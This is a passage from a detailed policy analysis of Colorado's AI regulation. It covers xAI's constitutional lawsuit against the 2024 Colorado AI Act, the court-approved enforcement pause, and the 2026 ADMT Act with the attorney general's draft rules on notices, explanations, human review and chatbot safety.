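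The claim about racial justice stretches the Act, whose duties concerned decisions about things like jobs and loans. An investigator would have asked how Grok ranked applicants and would have had little reason to examine what it told a student about history. xAI can reply that the same model does both tasks, so retraining it for one may change how it does the other.

The objection to disclosure fits the Act better, since it did require developers to publish statements. But a month earlier, in a related case, xAI had failed to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The judge refused to suspend that law because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" and had not shown it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

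xAI's second argument was that Colorado was regulating business in other states. The courts read the Constitution's Commerce Clause as limiting a state's power to do this, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. xAI has no offices in Colorado, and it complained that the Act could apply to a system developed and used elsewhere if it affected a single Colorado resident. It added that the burden on interstate trade far outweighed any local benefit. However, xAI also says that Grok has many registered users in Colorado, and states commonly regulate what outside companies sell to their residents. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although most of the farms were in other states.

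xAI also claimed the Act was too vague to satisfy due process because it did not adequately define terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "historical discrimination". Weiser's office could have clarified some of these terms by writing rules, but xAI argued that this power made the problem worse, because the same official would decide what the law meant and whom to punish under it.

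xAI's last argument was that the Act violated the Equal Protection Clause by forbidding discrimination Colorado disliked while permitting discrimination it favoured. The Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded the use of AI to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The warehouse company, for instance, could have used AI to advertise its jobs to more women.

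The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April to support this argument. It was the first time the department had intervened in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Weiser did not oppose the move, and opposing it would probably have failed, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 entitles the federal government to join an equal protection case that the US attorney general certifies as important to the public.

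The Justice Department (2026) described the exemption as one for discriminatory algorithms that advance diversity. It did not mention that the exemption covered widening a pool of candidates, which is different from choosing among them. The department argued more persuasively that, because the Act covered unintended effects as well as deliberate discrimination, a company that found a disparity in its results might adjust them by race or sex to avoid liability, even though no court had found anything unlawful. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* quotes the department's prediction that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

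That could happen, but it isn't the only way to comply. Suppose the warehouse company's tool ranks women lower because it penalises gaps in employment. The company could add points for being a woman, as the department feared, or it could stop penalising gaps for everyone. The Act also covered only *unlawful* differences in impact, although a nervous company might have acted before it knew which differences were unlawful.

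### What Weiser agreed not to enforce

On the day the Justice Department joined, all three parties asked the court to pause the case. StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit* quotes their motion, in which Weiser said he did not intend to write rules until the legislative session ended, or to enforce the law until the rules were finished. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on 27 April. He approved an arrangement that both sides wanted and did not rule on any of xAI's constitutional claims, although McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes this as a federal court blocking enforcement.

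The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) gives xAI until 28 days after Weiser's office adopts final rules to request a preliminary injunction, which would suspend enforcement while the case continues. Weiser may not begin an investigation or enforcement action over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. This restriction applies to the Colorado AI Act and any law enacted in the same legislative session that replaces or amends it. The legislature passed the ADMT Act that May to replace the Colorado AI Act, so the order almost certainly covers it, even though Polis signed it a day after the session was due to end.

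The order protects every company covered by the Colorado AI Act, whereas Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes a promise not to enforce the Act against xAI. Because this protection depends on when a violation occurred, Weiser's office cannot wait for the ruling and then pursue earlier violations.

If the office adopted final rules on 15 December 2026, for example, xAI could wait until 12 January to file. If the judge then ruled on 1 April, the order would bar the state from acting on violations up to 15 April. The state could not act against an employer that rejected people in February without giving them the explanations the ADMT Act requires, but it could act over rejections in May. Weiser's term as attorney general will have ended by then, but xAI sued him in his official capacity, so the order would bind his successor.

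The order leaves the office free to act under other laws, including the general ban on deceptive practices. It also appears not to cover the Chatbot Safety Act, a separate law.

Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil rights group, told StateScoop that the delay could harm Coloradans and that the protections were long overdue. The agreement had little effect on the 2024 Act, because legislators replaced the Act within weeks. Weiser's promise about the replacement mattered more. He made it on 24 April, a week before the bill was introduced, so he restricted his office's power to enforce a law that did not yet exist. Chung's order says that the pause "does not negatively impact nonparties", which would be hard to explain to the people rejected in February.

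In return, Weiser avoided an early ruling on a law he wanted to change, in a case where the other side would have quoted him repeatedly. A loss could also have weakened other states' laws. A promise limited to the 2024 Act would have been better for the public, but xAI might have refused it.

Weiser's answer to the complaint was due on 12 June, but the order suspended that deadline. The docket as of 16 November lists no answer, so the state has not yet set out its defence in court. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) reports that the rules were still an interim draft on 26 October, so xAI's 28 days had not begun.

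McDermott expects both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the ADMT Act too, but they will need to rewrite their complaints. The new law dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which was the main target of the equal protection claim and much of the free speech claim. They can still challenge the duties to provide notices and documentation, but the California ruling is an unhelpful precedent for xAI on that point.

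In September 2026 xAI also failed to block a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, and it has appealed. The judge ruled against xAI mainly because it waited about three months after the law passed to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Colorado could not easily make the same objection, because it agreed to xAI's timetable.

### Federal pressure after the repeal

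National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributes the effort to replace the Act partly to pressure from the Trump administration. That pressure may have contributed, but Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had promised to revise the Act in June 2024, before Trump returned to office. Polis's working group also published its plan for a narrower law on 17 March 2026, three weeks before xAI sued.

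In July 2026, the Trump administration made a proposal aimed at what it regards as ideology in state AI laws, which specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Legislators had repealed that ban two months earlier, but the proposal could still discourage other states from passing a similar law.

The White House had also issued a framework for national AI legislation in March, but by late October Congress had passed no law overriding state AI laws. Six months after the executive order, Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are* that states were increasingly passing AI laws, but narrower ones than before, on subjects such as chatbots used by children and AI used by employers. Colorado's two laws of 2026 fit that description.

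On 24 September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI immediately because reports of recent incidents had convinced them that unchecked development threatened the financial system, infrastructure and national security. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026), two of their conditions were that state attorneys general have full authority to enforce the federal law, which Weiser also wanted, and that the law not preempt state regulation. In his 2025 letter, Weiser had been willing to give up most state rules in exchange for a strong federal law.

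## The 2026 replacement law and the rules from Weiser's office

The ADMT Act grew out of the plan for a narrower law that Polis's working group published on 17 March 2026. Legislators were considering the bill by 1 May and passed it on 12 May, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Polis signed it two days later. It had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Its sponsors included Baisley, who had tried to repeal the Colorado AI Act, and Titone, who had sponsored it.

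The August 2025 negotiations failed over how far developers and deployers should be liable for discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* settles this mostly by relying on older law. A rejected applicant can still sue under the state's existing anti-discrimination statutes, and the court divides the fault between the developer and the deployer. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the product in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. The Act also voids most contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so a large software company can't use its standard contract to shift those costs to a small employer.

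### What the new law kept

The new law has no duty of reasonable care, no risk-management programs and no impact assessments, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. Companies no longer have to tell the attorney general when they discover discrimination. Legal services are no longer on the list of consequential decisions. The law also largely exempts insurers that already follow a separate Colorado law on algorithms, and most health-care providers in the state, except in decisions about their own staff.

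The law still gives people rights to information about a decision and to a second look at it. If the warehouse company uses its ranking tool on job applicants in 2027, it must tell them, though a prominent notice on its careers page is enough. If it rejects the 58-year-old applicant, it has 30 days to give her a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's part in it. It must also tell her how to find out the tool's name, who made it, and what personal data it used. She can correct a wrong date in her employment history, but not the score itself. She can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, which the company must allow "to the extent commercially reasonable". The company and the tool's developer must each keep records for three years to show that they complied.

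In the 2026 law, Weiser got much of what he had asked for in May 2025. Deployers must disclose their use of AI but do not have to write impact assessments, and the law takes effect in January 2027, as he had wanted. But legislators did not adopt his proposal to make developers write the assessments instead. Developers must tell their customers about known limitations, so a developer that has never tested its tool for age bias has little to report. Weiser's office later asked the public whether its rules should make developers disclose their test results, or admit that they had done no testing. Admitting this would take a developer almost no effort and would give employers a good deal of useful information.

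Weiser did not get his exemption for startups either. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the Act applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits, whereas California's rules leave out many smaller businesses. That matters less than it would have in 2024, because the Act now requires much less paperwork.

As under the 2024 Act, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and fines run up to $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, he must first notify the company and give it 60 days to do so. He can skip this step if he can show that the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. From January 2028 the office must tell legislators each year how many cases it has filed and how many cure periods it has offered. The same clause ends both the cure and reporting requirements on 1 January 2030, so legislators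 will receive only two reports.

Legislators cut companies' duties, which eased the enforcement burden Weiser had warned about. But they gave his department only $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would require 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days' work a week. The law covers most of the state's employers, landlords, lenders and schools. The department's consumer protection lawyers can do some of the work, as they did in writing the rules, but that leaves them less time for other cases.

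### When a score counts

The Act required the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations and consumers' rights by 1 January 2027, and allowed him to adopt others. His office took informal comments until 13 July 2026 and proposed rules on 11 August. It had planned to circulate a revised version by 23 September, but the interim draft is dated 6 October. The public had 20 days to study it before the hearing and the comment deadline, both on 26 October. The office had not adopted final rules by then.

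The most important question was when a tool "materially influences" a decision, because a company must give notice or an explanation only if it does. Under the statute, the tool's output must be more than a *de minimis* (trivial) factor and must affect the outcome. Weiser's department, the Colorado Department of Law, offered two ways to read this in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

Under Standard 1, an output would be *de minimis* only if its effect on the outcome was trifling or incidental, even if other factors counted for more. Standard 2 would treat an output as *de minimis* unless it was a substantial factor, and would allow a company to point to independent information that had played a significantly larger role.

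Under both standards, the office would presume material influence if a score, ranking or similar output concerned the person, the decision-maker saw it before or while deciding, and the decision was consistent with it. An output that filtered what the decision-maker saw could also trigger the presumption.

Under Standard 1, a company could rebut it by showing that the decision-maker had never seen the output, had recorded a judgement before seeing it, or had applied a fixed cut-off such as a minimum grade average. Under Standard 2, the company could show that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome, understood the subject, and had the authority to decide on that basis.

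According to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, companies could more easily argue under Standard 2 that their tools fell outside the Act. The office chose Standard 2 for the interim draft. Crenshaw, who wrote to the office for the US Chamber of Commerce, a national business federation, said the draft also accepts fixed cut-offs and other evidence from the time of the decision.

Suppose a woman applies to rent an apartment in Denver. The landlord's screening software scores her 48 out of 100, and the property manager refuses her after looking only at the score. The presumption applies because the score was about her, the manager saw it before deciding, and the refusal is consistent with the low score. Since the manager considered nothing else, the landlord has no good way to rebut it. She is entitled to an explanation and her data, and can ask for a human review.

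Suppose the manager also reads her pay slips and calls her previous landlord, who says she left owing four months' rent. The manager is experienced in judging such records, could have accepted her despite the score, and writes down the reasons for refusing her. The presumption still arises, because the same three facts are true, but the landlord can probably rebut it. If the landlord does, it owes her nothing under the Act, though federal credit-reporting law may still entitle her to a notice. The landlord's case would have been harder to make under Standard 1, because the manager had already seen the score and the landlord would have had to show that it barely mattered.

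Standard 2 has practical advantages. It resembles the "human involved" level in Weiser's privacy rules. It also resembles California's test, which excludes a tool if a person who understands its output considers other relevant information and has the power to decide differently, so a landlord operating in both states could train its managers once. But Standard 2 fits the statute less well. The Act excludes only "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses", and a score that accounted for a fifth of the manager's decision is hardly trivial. A consumer group could reasonably argue in court that the office had narrowed the law.

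The landlord also decides for itself whether it has rebutted the presumption. If it gets this wrong, the renter hears nothing and has no reason to complain, so the consumer groups' objections are persuasive. In July, EPIC's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), written with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay, welcomed the office's decision to write rules that support consumers. In October, the three groups called the proposed rules for the ADMT Act a positive step but asked for stronger ones. Kara Williams of EPIC told the hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

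In September, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* warned that the rules could cover a broad range of ordinary business activity. In October, Crenshaw argued that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as an accurate tool will trigger it, so the rule "penalizes accuracy". This describes the trigger fairly, but that reviewer's work would rebut the presumption. The main burden is keeping notes of what the reviewer read. Without a presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what influenced a property manager's thinking, usually with only the landlord's own records as evidence.

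### Reasons, sources and human review

The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, went beyond what the statute plainly requires. The Act requires a description of the decision and the tool's role in it. The draft added the principal reasons for the decision and, if a score was among them, the score itself. In one of its examples, a landlord charges a tenant two months' rent as a deposit instead of one because software rated her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100. The landlord must tell her this and identify the rental history and credit score behind the rating. A reference to "internal standards" would not be enough. A company that cannot explain how its tool influenced a decision would violate the rule, which could keep some opaque tools out of use.

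These provisions restored much of the 2024 Act's right to reasons, which legislators had left out of the new statute. They also broadly match the disclosures Weiser called for in September 2025.

The draft also required deployers to name each source of personal data, including data brokers, courts, schools and employers. If a broker had bought the data from someone else, the deployer had to name the original source too. The interim draft kept the naming requirement and presumed that a deployer knows where its vendors get their data. Crenshaw called this unworkable for companies with many suppliers and asked that they disclose only categories, such as "public records".

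If the software had matched the Denver renter with another woman's eviction, a category would not help her much, because she would need to know which company held the false record to correct it. The statute also lists "sources" separately from "types" and "categories", which supports the office's reading. But the statute limits the duty to cases where the deployer receives the necessary information from the developer. The Chamber therefore has a better argument against the presumption about vendors than against naming sources at all.

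The statute requires human review by a trained person with authority to override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, understand the main factors behind the output, and "not default to the system output". Crenshaw wrote that the statute requires only the training and authority, omitting these other duties. The August draft added that the reviewer should, where feasible, be someone other than the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. Under the draft, managers could not steer the result, and the reviewer could not use an automated tool to help.

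The draft's basic test was whether the review could change the outcome. It gave the example of a tenant whose landlord refuses to renew her lease. If the software counted rule violations that the landlord had already cleared her of, rerunning it would produce the same result, so the reviewer must read her evidence. If her record is spotless and the software still predicts that she won't pay, the reviewer should check whether the software is working. In a third example, a shop rejects a customer for its credit card, and the reviewer only confirms that the software worked and that the customer's credit score was below the limit. That is sensible for a store card, but it comes close to the deference to software that the statute forbids.

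A company could refuse a review if it proved with specific evidence that the review was not commercially reasonable. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable where the harm was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, with housing as its example. The company had 45 days to finish the review and had to suspend the adverse decision in the meantime where possible. A landlord can let an existing tenant stay for 45 days much more easily than hold an empty flat for an applicant, and the rejected warehouse worker may win her review after someone else has taken the job.

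### The Chatbot Safety Act

Polis signed the Chatbot Safety Act on 29 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*. The department's web page gives 1 July, but Davis Polk also gives 29 May, so 1 July is probably a mistake.

The Act covers conversational AI services open to the public. Companies that run these services must estimate users' ages and tell users they are talking to AI. They must protect teenagers from sexually explicit content and from responses that simulate emotional dependence, and give them privacy tools. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide or self-harm, and may not present a chatbot's answers as equivalent to those of a licensed professional. These duties closely match the harms Weiser had described to Congress.

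The Act did not require rules. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, Weiser chose to write them because the Act gives little detail about part of the annual report that companies must send his office. The report must include any additional measures of their safeguards that the attorney general chooses, and without rules a company could not know what to record during the year.

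The proposed rules would usually exempt a chatbot that only answers billing questions or reports on a delivery, provided it cannot produce sexual content or discuss self-harm. Companies would have to measure suicide risk with methods that researchers have tested, such as the Columbia scale, a standard set of screening questions. The rules would limit the use of points and similar rewards to keep minors talking. They would also distinguish a false claim to be a therapist from a role-play involving one, based on what a reasonable user would believe.

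### The start date and the handover

Technology, banking and other groups told the office that the time to prepare was too short and that the rules might conflict with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months to comply after publication of the final rules, a grace period, or staged deadlines. It also asked the office to estimate what the rules would cost, a reasonable request, particularly as Weiser had criticised the 2024 Act for its costs.

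A twelve-month delay is harder to justify. Colorado first promised people notice and explanations from February 2026, and the office can't postpone the statute, which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. But companies will have only weeks to adapt their forms and software to the final rules, so some leniency at the start is fair.

Weiser's office offered that leniency in a letter accompanying the interim draft. The office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and use "appropriate discretion" while companies came into compliance. Crenshaw objected that the statement does not define either phrase or bind the office in later cases. The Chamber wanted the policy in the rules themselves, with a chance to fix violations and a clarification that "knowing" and "repeated" violations do not include isolated errors.

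Crenshaw is right that the letter isn't binding, and it adds little to the statute. A company that breaks the ADMT Act by mistake for the first time will normally get 60 days to fix the problem anyway, and the court order in xAI's case already delays enforcement. The letter may matter more to the people the Act protects. A landlord who never learns about the law isn't violating it intentionally, but the renter still gets no explanation.

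Weiser will also have little time to apply the policy himself. He becomes governor on 12 January 2027, eleven days after both laws take effect, and his successor as attorney general will decide which violations are egregious. The successor can keep the policy, drop it or begin amending the rules. Weiser could make the leniency much harder to reverse by putting it in the final rules.
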